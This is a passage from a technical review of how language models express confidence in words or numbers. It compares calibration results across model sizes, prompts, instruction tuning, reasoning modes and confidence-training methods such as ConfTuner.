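The examples made all three models slightly better on arithmetic and slightly worse on trivia. The largest change was Qwen3-8B's decline on trivia. These results support the advice against examples for small models, but they don't show whether examples still help the largest ones.

Models of similar size can also respond to the same prompt in opposite ways. In *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about images, step-by-step reasoning lowered the ECE of Qwen2-VL-7B from 0.168 to 0.070 on one test. It worsened the calibration of MiniCPM-V-2.6, an 8B model. A prompt that works for one 7B model therefore needs to be retested before it is used with another.

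Minor changes in wording seem to matter more for small models. Xia and colleagues reworded the request for a confidence and checked how closely the new confidences followed the old ones. Confidences from models with 32B parameters or fewer were less stable, especially when the prompt offered a list of phrases to choose from. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet each gave confidences on 100 questions under two similar wordings, and the correlations between wordings were 0.84 to 0.88. This suggests that, in the strongest models, wording has a limited effect on which answers get high confidence. A correlation can't show whether one wording produces higher confidence overall, because it stays the same if every confidence under that wording rises by ten points.

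### Judging an answer in a fresh session

Asking for confidence in a fresh session was the most reliable prompt Xiong and colleagues tried on GPT-4, but it takes two requests per question. On GPT-3.5, asking for several guesses did better and takes only one request, which is partly why they recommend it in practice. How the prompt labels the answer can matter too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also tests prompts that present an answer as the user's.

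Even a 3B model seems able to judge its own answers to some extent. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, tested five models, from one with 3B parameters up to GPT-4.1. In the simplest of their methods, the model writes an answer, and a separate prompt asks whether that answer is correct, with two options to choose from. The confidence is the token probability of the "correct" option. These are the AUROCs:

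| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Medical entrance exams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.708 | 0.622 | 0.639 |

The 3B model was slightly better than GPT-4.1 at detecting its own errors on two of the three question sets, even though GPT-4.1 got many more questions right. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that this ability doesn't depend on size. They compared all five models using the best of nine methods for each model and question set, which makes every model look somewhat better than it would to a user who had to choose one method in advance.

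These are token probabilities, not stated confidences, and a small model may lose much of the information they contain when it states a number, as Gemma 3 4B did. With an open model, asking a yes-or-no question and reading the token probability may work better than trying new ways to ask for a percentage.

### Telling a model to be cautious

Most models are overconfident, but telling GPT-3.5 to be cautious rather than confident barely changed its calibration. Xiong and colleagues added one of two sentences to a step-by-step prompt, and ECE was 0.274 with "You are a confident GPT" and 0.281 with "You are a cautious GPT".

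A direct instruction about the numbers has more effect. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to be very cautious and to "assign low confidence to most of your answers". On a set of object-counting questions, the model had previously stated 100% confidence in answers that were right about half the time. With the instruction, the answers it gave with 100% confidence were right about 90% of the time, and those it gave with 10% confidence were right about 10% of the time.

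Their full method asks each question five times, with instructions ranging from very cautious to very confident. It then calculates

confidence = m × a × 1 / (1 + s/m)

where m is the average of the five stated confidences, s is their standard deviation, and a is the share of the replies that give the most common answer. Suppose the five confidences are 60%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 100%, and four of the five answers agree. Then m is 84%, a is 0.8, and the last factor is about 0.85, so the final confidence is 57%.

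No factor after m can exceed 1, so the method can only lower the average, which suits overconfident models. With step-by-step reasoning, it reduced average ECE from 0.298 to 0.127 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.107 to 0.072 for GPT-4. But it can lower the average too much when a model starts with a smaller error. For Llama 3 70B without step-by-step reasoning, it raised ECE on business ethics from 0.150 to 0.265.

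The method also improved error detection, raising GPT-4's average AUROC with step-by-step reasoning from 0.655 to 0.811. Much of that gain may come from comparing five replies instead of relying on one, which requires five times as many requests.

### What to try first

In these studies, no prompt makes stated confidence reliable for models below about 3B parameters. Token probabilities are a better starting point when they are available.

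With models of about 3B to 9B parameters, a sensible first step is to ask for one answer and the probability that it is correct, without worked examples. If the model follows formats reliably, the next step is to test asking for a probability for each possible answer, including "None of the above" for open questions. A program should check that these probabilities add up to 1. For mathematics problems, though, a single answer with one probability is safer.

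For models of about 30B or more, and for the main commercial models, the combined prompt from Yang and colleagues is a good first choice. Asking for two to four guesses or a full distribution is the next option. These prompts may make ECE worse if it is already below about 0.05. A fresh session is worth the extra request when missing an error would be serious. Changing the scale to 0–20 is easy to test at any model size, as is asking for phrases instead of numbers.

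A trial on a few hundred questions with known answers should compare AUROC as well as ECE, because recalibration can later correct a high ECE but not a low AUROC.

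## Do words express confidence better than numbers, and does size matter?

Words are not consistently better than numbers at expressing confidence. In most studies where words do better, they get extra help from a second model that reads the reply or from questions with known answers. Larger models use probability words more consistently than small ones, but there is little sign that this consistency makes the words better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

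A model can express confidence in words by picking a phrase from a list in the prompt or by hedging freely within its answer, as in "I think the tower opened in 1889, but I'm not sure." A program can easily find a phrase from a list. Free hedging is closer to how people talk, but it is harder to interpret because one reply may contain several hedges, and a reply with none may reflect either certainty or a failure to follow the request to express confidence.

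### Three ways to turn words into numbers

Researchers must assign a number to each phrase before they can calculate ECE. Even for AUROC, they must decide whether "probably" ranks above "I think". Wang and Zhang describe three common solutions.

One way to convert words into numbers is to survey people. If respondents take "likely" to mean 70% on average, every answer that the model marks "likely" counts as 70%. This shows what a typical reader would understand, but readers differ a lot. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, cites research in which people used "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take "possible" to mean a higher chance when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if the two are equally common.

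Another solution is to assign each phrase a number based on how often the model is right when it uses that phrase. If a model gets 20 of the 31 answers containing "fairly certain" right, the phrase counts as 64.5%. This requires questions with known answers, and the number may be far from what a reader would take the phrase to mean.

The third method is to have another model, the judge, score how certain the reply sounds. This can handle any wording, but it takes extra compute, and the judge's errors affect the result.

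### Choosing a phrase from a list

Tian and colleagues tried the first two methods on the five large chat models described earlier. They took their survey values from 123 people who had responded on social media, and their accuracy values from a separate set of questions. This table gives the ECE on science exam questions when the model makes one guess:

| Model | Number as stated | Number after temperature scaling | Phrase, survey value | Phrase, accuracy value |
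| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.234 | 0.084 | 0.166 | 0.064 |
| GPT-4 | 0.201 | 0.084 | 0.148 | 0.028 |
| Claude 1 | 0.265 | 0.103 | 0.253 | 0.089 |
| Claude 2 | 0.204 | 0.054 | 0.238 | 0.049 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.196 | 0.053 | 0.071 | 0.019 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that models express uncertainty at least as well with numbers as with words. When phrases are converted to probabilities using survey values, the two perform about equally. Phrases had the lower ECE in eight of the 15 combinations of model and question set, and numbers in the other seven.

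With accuracy values, phrases look much better, but comparing them with unadjusted numbers is unfair because only the phrases have been corrected using known answers. When temperature scaling was used to correct the numbers too, the phrases still had the lower ECE in 11 of the 15 combinations. However, the phrases' correction is more flexible because it sets a separate value for each phrase instead of using a single temperature for all the numbers.

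On the science questions, however, numbers were better than accuracy-fitted phrases for finding errors and choosing which questions to answer, in all five models. For GPT-3.5, the score was 0.744 with numbers and 0.674 with phrases.

All five models are large, so these results can't show whether small models do better with words.

### Hedging scored by a judge

Tao and colleagues give the strongest evidence that words express confidence better than numbers. Their prompt, described earlier, asked for hedges and a number in the same reply. It allowed only a letter on the answer line, so any hedge had to go in the short explanation above it. The researchers then deleted the number and had Llama 4 Maverick rate from 0 to 1 how certain the rest of the reply sounded. One example in the judge's prompt gives 0.8 to an answer that begins "I think".

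Averaged over the 80 models, judged hedging was roughly 10% better than the next best method on both ECE and AUROC, ahead of numeric confidence and token probability. But the advantage depends heavily on size, as the Qwen3 results without reasoning mode show:

| Model | ECE, numbers | ECE, judged hedging | AUROC, numbers | AUROC, judged hedging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.663 | 0.356 | 0.526 | 0.763 |
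| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.499 | 0.337 | 0.584 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.370 | 0.328 | 0.691 | 0.743 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.320 | 0.299 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.704 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.228 | 0.218 | 0.689 | 0.705 |

Judged hedging improves AUROC over numbers by 0.237 at 0.6B parameters, but by only 0.016 at 32B. Among the strongest models, numbers are often as good or better. GPT-4.1 scores 0.748 with both methods, while DeepSeek's reasoning model scores 0.776 with numbers and 0.741 with judged hedging. Much of judged hedging's average advantage therefore comes from weak models.

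Tao and colleagues don't think a 0.6B model hedges more informatively than a 32B one. Small models often follow the instructions badly or leave out hedges. The judge tends to mark such replies as uncertain, and many of them are wrong. The score therefore reflects failures to follow instructions that happen to coincide with wrong answers.

Suppose a small model never hedges. Of its 100 replies, 30 are badly formed and only 3 of those are right, while 28 of the other 70 are right. If the judge gives every badly formed reply a low score and every other reply the same high score, AUROC is

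(28 × 27 + ½ × (28 × 42 + 3 × 27)) / (31 × 69) ≈ 0.65

The model has expressed no doubt about anything, yet its "hedging" beats most of the numeric scores for small models in earlier sections. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which has had no training in following requests, fits this explanation. Its AUROC is 0.501 with numbers and 0.784 with judged hedging. (The very worst replies don't count, because the study left out unreadable ones.)

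The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, may also give some answers low scores because they are wrong, even though its instructions are to score only how certain the reply sounds. It is given the question, and it gets most of these questions right when it answers them itself. This would help small models most, because they make more errors that the judge could detect. The researchers' check on the judge doesn't rule this out, because it used sentences with no known answer, such as a claim that someone believes it is "probable" that their boss owns a blue car. In that check, stronger words received higher scores.

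A judge that catches small models' errors is useful regardless of why it catches them. But anyone who has the compute to run a 400B model on every reply from a 0.6B model should consider having the larger model answer the questions instead.

### Does a phrase keep its value on another test?

Fitting a confidence value to each phrase is useful only if the value still holds on new questions. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with seven models and seven question sets covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine, law and common sense. They measured how often each model was right when it used each phrase on the training questions from one set, then used those accuracies as the model's confidence on test questions from the same set or from the other six.

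| Model | ECE, phrases, same set | ECE, phrases, other sets | ECE, numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.079 | 0.236 | 0.218 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.077 | 0.204 | 0.180 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.048 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.106 | 0.248 | 0.245 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.101 | 0.160 | 0.227 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.077 | 0.172 | 0.128 |
| GPT-4o | 0.086 | 0.118 | 0.076 |
| Average | 0.082 | 0.177 | 0.166 |

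Within a set, phrases did better than numbers on average, but again only the phrases had been corrected using known answers. When that correction was applied to other sets, phrases lost their advantage, and numbers had the lower ECE for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Shen found a similar problem when correcting numbers, as a temperature that suited one test could be badly wrong for another.

The main reason is that answers given with the same phrase are correct less often when the questions are harder. Across the seven question sets, the correlation between the accuracy of a model's phrases and its overall accuracy averaged 0.76. A model that uses "probably" for both easy and hard questions has the same problem as one whose numeric confidence stays near 90%.

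Size improves the calibration of phrases about as much as that of numbers. From Qwen2.5-7B to 32B, ECE on other datasets fell by 56% for phrases and 59% for numbers. Liu and colleagues conclude that stronger models have a better grasp of these phrases, because the accuracy of answers given with each phrase varied less between datasets. Part of this could be because a stronger model's overall accuracy varies less between datasets, which would make its phrases look more stable even if it used them no more carefully.

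Even in the larger models, the order of the phrases by accuracy changed considerably from one set to another. Liu and colleagues ranked each model's phrases by accuracy on every set and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.12 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.35 for 14B and 0.37 for 32B, where 1 would mean the same order on every set. When they kept only phrases that appeared at least 100 times, the 32B model's average fell to 0.24. A phrase that accompanies a model's most accurate answers in medicine may therefore accompany some of its less accurate answers in law.

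Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, ran a related test on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They measured consistency instead of accuracy, asking each question several more times and counting how many of the new replies didn't contradict the original sentence. The value of a phrase is the average consistency of the sentences that contain it. This tests whether a phrase reflects how consistent the model's answers are, which may differ from how often they are right.

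In Qwen3, confidence phrases became more stable with size. Using values from one set of questions to predict consistency on another gave an average error of 0.26 at 0.6B, 0.20 at 4B and 0.13 at 32B. The GPT-5 family didn't follow this trend. The average error was 0.26 for nano, 0.19 for mini and 0.26 for the full model.

The phrases didn't become more distinct as models grew. In Qwen3, the relative spread between their values shrank from 0.24 at 0.6B to 0.17 at 32B. This may partly explain the smaller prediction error, since similar values are easier to predict.

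The larger Qwen3 models mostly distinguished hedging from not hedging. When "no hedge" was counted as one of the phrases, Qwen3-32B ranked its phrases in nearly the same order from set to set, with a correlation of 0.88. The correlation was only 0.27 when "no hedge" was excluded. Users of such a model may learn more from whether it hedges than from which hedge it uses.

Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt telling models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty. The phrases became less distinct in all four models tested, and the spread for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

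### Do models read probability words as people do?

Even a well-chosen phrase can mislead a reader who takes it to mean something else. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the replies with averages from 20 older studies of people.

The models put the words in the same order as people and matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most other words higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models also placed opposites more symmetrically around 50. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, compared with 85 for people. However, a Fortune article (2026) by a researcher behind a different comparison reports that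 models often fail to match people when communicating uncertainty.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance and a patient takes it to mean 18%. If the model says side effects are unlikely, the patient will be too reassured, even if the model's estimate of the risk is perfect.

A larger model doesn't reliably remove the upward shift. The shift is statistically significant across the 19 models, most of which are commercial ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Greater size may still reduce it, since Llama 3 8B and a 14B Qwen model were furthest from the human values, but Petridis and colleagues didn't test this.

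The researchers found a clearer effect of size on whether models use words consistently. They gave each model a number, asked for a word or phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. A model might turn 83 into "very likely" and "very likely" back into 90, an error of 7 points. They did this 150 times per model.

| Family | Smaller to larger | Average error in points |
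| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | nano, mini, full | 26.8, 9.0, 5.0 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 15.0, 6.0, 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | mini, full | 12.8, 7.1 |
| Gemma 4 | 8B, 26B | 20.7, 7.6 |

GPT-5.4 nano, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and the 14B Qwen model all had average errors above 25, the error a model would get by ignoring the phrase and always answering 50. When asked to explain its reading of "impossible", GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale, and in one case gave the word a 90% chance. But its numeric confidence was good enough to be useful in Burleigh's test on school assessments, so numbers look like the safer choice for a small model like this one.

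These results show how well a model converts between numbers and words, not whether its confidence matches its accuracy. A model can turn 90% into "very likely" and back without error and still be wrong on half the answers it calls very likely.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, seem to contradict the finding that models read these words roughly as people do. They collected human values for 115 phrases and compared them with values fitted to GPT-4o's results on science exam questions:

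| Phrase | Human value | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Duan and colleagues take the differences as evidence that GPT-4o uses these phrases with different meanings. But they chose the fitted values to predict whether its answers were right. A value of 0.36 for "very likely" suggests that GPT-4o was often wrong when it used the phrase, which could be overconfidence rather than a different meaning. The 0.00 for "likely" probably comes from very few answers, since they fitted the values on only 300 questions from each set.

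The fitted values are still useful for finding errors. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's phrases had an AUROC of 0.41 when converted to numbers with the human values, which is worse than chance, and about 0.6 with the fitted values. Duan and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 used a wider range of phrases on GSM8K than Llama models of 3B and 8B. When a small model repeats a few confident phrases, any conversion to numbers can do little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

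### Do phrases, numbers and refusals express the same uncertainty?

A model can also express doubt by answering "I don't know". If hedges, low numbers and refusals all came from one internal signal, a model that was good at expressing doubt in one of these ways should be good at the others. In Tao and colleagues' results, AUROCs for words and numbers are only weakly related across models, which suggests that the signals differ at least in part.

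Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, looked for a signal inside Qwen3-4B that is shared across three ways of expressing confidence: completing a sentence with a word such as "is" or "might", answering with the option of "I don't know", and rating its confidence from 1 to 5. They used 450 short stories, such as one about a pencil in a red, white or blue box. In 150 of them, the clues settle the question, for example by ruling out the red and white boxes. In the other 300, they leave it open.

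When the clues left the question open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases with words, 27% with the option to abstain, and 80% with numbers. The rating task was ambiguous, which weakens this evidence for words. The model had to rate its confidence before giving any answer, so a 5 could mean that it was sure the clues were insufficient, but Mazzaccara and colleagues counted every 5 on these stories as an error.

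They then searched the model's middle layers for features (patterns of internal activity) that were stronger in the uncertain stories and pushed the model towards "might" or "could". When they suppressed the top 20 of these features on stories where the model had correctly hedged, its accuracy fell from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the top 20 features for certainty had no effect on its certain answers. They conclude that the model is certain by default and hedges only when a small group of features overrides this.

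Strengthening the same 20 uncertainty features threefold corrected many of the model's errors, but mainly in words:

| Way of expressing doubt | Errors corrected |
| --- | --- |
| Words such as "might" | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 30 of 82 |
| Number below 5 | 1 of 241 |

Hedging and abstaining therefore share at least part of a mechanism. The researchers had chosen these features for their effect on "might" and "could", so the features wouldn't necessarily have affected "I don't know". Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence ratings help predict which questions a model will decline, which also points to some overlap.

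The result for numbers is harder to interpret, because the features may have little to do with numeric ratings or may affect them too weakly to change the outcome. The model already gave "5" an average probability of 95% on these errors, and strengthening the features lowered its expected rating slightly. A weak effect would fit the earlier finding on Gemma 3 4B, whose activations contained information about its errors that its saturated numbers hardly showed. Mazzaccara and colleagues tested only one 4B model without reasoning mode, so it is unknown whether words and numbers depend on the same signal in larger models.

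## At a fixed size, what do training and longer reasoning change?

At a given size, models usually state their confidence more accurately if they reason at length before answering, or if their training targets confidence directly. The effect of ordinary instruction tuning is less clear. Two studies tested the same 4B Qwen3 model, and one found that tuning improved its stated confidence while the other found that tuning made it worse.

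### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Tao and colleagues gave the same MMLU-Pro questions to base and instruction-tuned versions of six Qwen3 models. Each cell gives the base model's result, then the tuned model's:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, numeric confidence | AUROC, numeric confidence | ECE, token probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.5%, 24.8% | 0.711, 0.663 | 0.501, 0.526 | 0.546, 0.579 |
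| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.4%, 39.9% | 0.539, 0.499 | 0.538, 0.584 | 0.435, 0.539 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6%, 52.9% | 0.403, 0.370 | 0.643, 0.691 | 0.324, 0.418 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6%, 58.7% | 0.359, 0.320 | 0.660, 0.712 | 0.310, 0.363 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.3%, 63.2% | 0.335, 0.266 | 0.624, 0.704 | 0.270, 0.292 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.4%, 66.2% | 0.324, 0.264 | 0.637, 0.733 | 0.253, 0.269 |

Tuning improved numeric confidence on both measures at every size. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this, since the 4B model's accuracy hardly changed. Tuning worsened the expected calibration error of token probability at all six sizes, according to the appendix of Tao and colleagues' paper, although they write that tuning improved its calibration.

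*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, tests base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen3 (4B and 30B) and Gemma 3 (4B and 27B). For each four-option MMLU question, the researchers presented each option in turn as the answer and asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. For numeric confidence, expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.393 for the base models and 0.608 for the tuned models in their usual chat format. For Qwen3 4B, ECE rose from 0.454 to 0.654.

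When the tuned models received the plain-text prompt meant for base models, their average ECE was 0.549, so most of the increase came from tuning rather than the chat format. The chat format made ECE clearly worse in four of the six models, but it improved Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.649 to 0.513.

### Can both results be right?

The biggest difference between the studies is which answers the models rated. Tao and colleagues had each model rate the answer it chose, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had each model rate all four options. Only one option is correct, so a calibrated model's confidence would average 25% across the four.

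Suppose a model gets 73% of questions right and states 90% confidence in any answer presented as its own. If it rates only the answers it chose, its ECE is 0.17. If it rates all four options, its ECE is 0.65. Tuned Qwen3 4B closely matched the second case in the second study, with an accuracy of 73.0% and an ECE of 0.654. Much of its error therefore probably comes from high confidence in wrong options that it wouldn't have chosen. This is a fault, because a model that checked those options should have rejected many of them, but it matters less when a user asks about the answer the model gave.

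The studies also obtained the confidence number differently. Tao and colleagues read it from the model's reply, which included a short analysis. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for no analysis and compared the model's probabilities for all the whole numbers from 0 to 100. They corrected these probabilities for the model's general bias toward certain numbers, so their result may differ from the number a user would see.

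Both studies found that tuning worsens the calibration of token probability. In the second, average ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.220. Tao and colleagues' results are more relevant to stated confidence in a model's chosen answer, and there the tuned models did better. But those results cover only one model family and exclude unreadable replies, which base models may produce more often. A direct test would have the same base and tuned models rate both their chosen answers and all the options.

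Instruction tuning often includes training with a reward model, which scores possible replies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research showing that reward models tend to give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are right. *Wired for Overconfidence* also suggests that tuning may strengthen a tendency to state high confidence, but it examined only tuned models, so it couldn't test this.

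### More confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They placed the same answer either in the model's part of the conversation or in the user's. This table shows how much higher confidence was, in percentage points, when the answer appeared to be the model's own:

| Model | Numeric confidence | Worded confidence |
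| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average | 18.1 | 26.8 |

According to the paper's summary, models give "up to 26% higher confidence" to their own responses, but 26% appears to be the average for worded confidence, not the maximum. Model size has no consistent effect on this bias, which nearly disappears in the larger Llama model but is stronger in the larger Qwen3 model. GPT-5.2 also has the bias, at 11.2 points when confidence is given as a number and 22.2 points when it is given in words.

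Part of the difference may come from the wording of the question, which used "your answer" when the answer was in the model's part of the conversation and "the answer" when it was in the user's.

The researchers suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is. In the tuned models, this reduced the average ECE of numeric confidence from 0.608 to 0.429, still above the base models' 0.393. For worded confidence, ECE fell from 0.501 to 0.240, below the base models' 0.340. But because three-quarters of the rated answers were wrong, lowering confidence in every answer would also have reduced ECE. The paper doesn't report AUROC, so we don't know whether presenting answers this way makes errors easier to find.

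### Reasoning mode

The Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning mode, so we can compare the two at the same size. In this table from the appendix of Tao and colleagues' paper, each cell gives the result without reasoning mode and then with it. The last column is the upper limit on average confidence (accuracy plus ECE).

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Upper limit on average confidence |
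| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.8%, 41.5% | 0.663, 0.556 | 0.526, 0.519 | 91%, 97% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9%, 69.5% | 0.499, 0.249 | 0.584, 0.686 | 90%, 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9%, 76.6% | 0.370, 0.165 | 0.691, 0.783 | 90%, 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.7%, 84.0% | 0.320, 0.073 | 0.712, 0.764 | 91%, 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.2%, 82.9% | 0.266, 0.096 | 0.704, 0.750 | 90%, 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.7%, 84.1% | 0.228, 0.099 | 0.689, 0.733 | 93%, 94% |
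| Qwen3-235B | 72.8%, 88.0% | 0.193, 0.025 | 0.727, 0.778 | 92%, 91% |

Reasoning mode greatly reduced ECE in every model except the smallest. As with larger models, the lower ECE comes mainly from better answers. Accuracy rose by 14 to 30 points, while the limit on average confidence hardly moved. Tao and colleagues, however, say that reasoning mode reduces ECE "without needing higher accuracy". AUROC also rose by 0.04 to 0.10 in every model except the 0.6B one, and higher accuracy alone wouldn't cause that.

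With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-4B did slightly better than GPT-4.1 on both measures of confidence, though it got slightly fewer questions right (76.6% against 79.1%). Its ECE was 0.165 against 0.176, and its AUROC was 0.783 against 0.748.

These results probably make reasoning mode look better than it is, because the study left out replies that ran out of space before the reasoning was finished. If the 67% accuracy reported in the main text for Qwen3-235B counts such replies as wrong, the study left out about a quarter of that model's replies.

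On harder questions, reasoning models are still very overconfident. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten replies per question from Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and Gemma4-E2B on a large set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%, and most wrong answers also came with high confidence.

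Qwen3-8B had an average ECE of 0.344 and an accuracy of 59.3% on eight mathematics tests. On eight tests of general knowledge and reasoning, its average ECE was 0.469 and its accuracy was 45.4%. Average confidence cannot exceed the sum of accuracy and ECE, so it was at most 94% on the mathematics tests and 92% on the others. These limits are close to the 91% on MMLU-Pro. The model's low ECE of 0.073 on MMLU-Pro therefore depended on how many of those questions it could answer correctly.

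GPT-5 also did better with more reasoning, but only up to the standard level. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran it on ConfidenceBench at three levels of reasoning effort and found Brier scores of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. The difference between standard and high is too small to mean much on 200 questions. They conclude that reasoning and size seem to improve calibration independently, but they varied effort only for the full GPT-5, so they couldn't check whether it has the same effect in smaller models. The Brier score also improves with accuracy, so a better score doesn't by itself show better calibration.

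### Does longer reasoning increase overconfidence?

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that longer reasoning worsens calibration, but the evidence is weak. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for increasing lengths. The model read statements from climate reports and guessed whether experts had marked each one as low, medium, high or very high confidence. With more reasoning, its guesses leaned further towards high confidence, while accuracy stopped improving and then declined.

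*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites this as a finding that longer reasoning worsens calibration. But the model was judging how confident experts were in a claim, not how likely its own answer was to be correct. A model could overestimate the experts' confidence and still accurately judge whether its own answers are correct.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that a model settles on an answer early and then writes text that mostly supports it. If the answer is wrong, longer reasoning would then raise confidence without correcting it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions, with up to about 2,048 tokens of reasoning.

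The results don't support the theory. ECE fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning, so calibration was best when the model reasoned longest. The paper also reports that confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every reasoning length. These figures can't both be right, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Only 574 of the 1,368 requests to the study's two models produced valid responses.

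When a model lacks the facts it needs, longer reasoning may lead it from doubt to a false answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning led models to attempt more answers, including more false ones. In one example, GPT-oss-20B first expressed uncertainty, then became more confident as it reasoned, and gave a wrong answer. One example doesn't establish how often this happens.

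Other studies found no such effect, or the opposite one. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning length had almost no effect on confidence in most models, and that its direction varied. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), which used tasks with several correct solutions, found that longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence and less overconfidence.

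The effect may depend on whether the model can work out the answer. A model can find an arithmetic mistake by checking its steps, but it can't recover a date it never learned. This would fit another result from Tao and colleagues, that ratings of how much an answer hedged separated right answers from wrong ones more than 10% better in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in law and history.

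### A failed plan and a rescue on Gemma 3 4B

Ordinary tuning doesn't explicitly teach a model which of its answers are likely to be right. Cacioli tried to teach this to Gemma 3 4B in the follow-up study described earlier. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model to give its most common answer with that confidence.

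Under the preregistered plan, training used only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on false answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets, so the training data contained almost no examples of low confidence. On 1,000 new questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. The preregistered rules called for stopping the experiment after this result.

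In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli trained the model again on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. It was 0.501 in a control run with the same targets assigned to random questions, so learning the reply format wasn't enough to produce the gain.

The trained model used almost only two values:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

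The low confidences are about 17 points too low and the high ones about 18 points too high, but recalibration could correct them. The model probably learned only two values because, for most questions, the ten answers had been all correct or all wrong.

The training also reduced accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%. Accuracy fell to 49.6% in the filtered version too, so training on false answers probably wasn't the main cause.

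On MMLU, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy seemed to jump from 54.2% to 77.4%, far above the 58.1% that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured for the tuned model. Trivia training probably didn't teach the model that much. The trained model also wrote its answers in a different format, which required different scoring software, so the format change may explain part of the jump.

### ConfTuner

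Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid the need for target confidences. Their method looks at the probability qᵢ that the model will state each whole number i from 0 to 100. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training minimises

loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

The loss is the average Brier score over all the confidences the model might state, so it is lowest when the model states its true chance of being right. The method therefore needs only one answer to each training question and a record of whether that answer was right.

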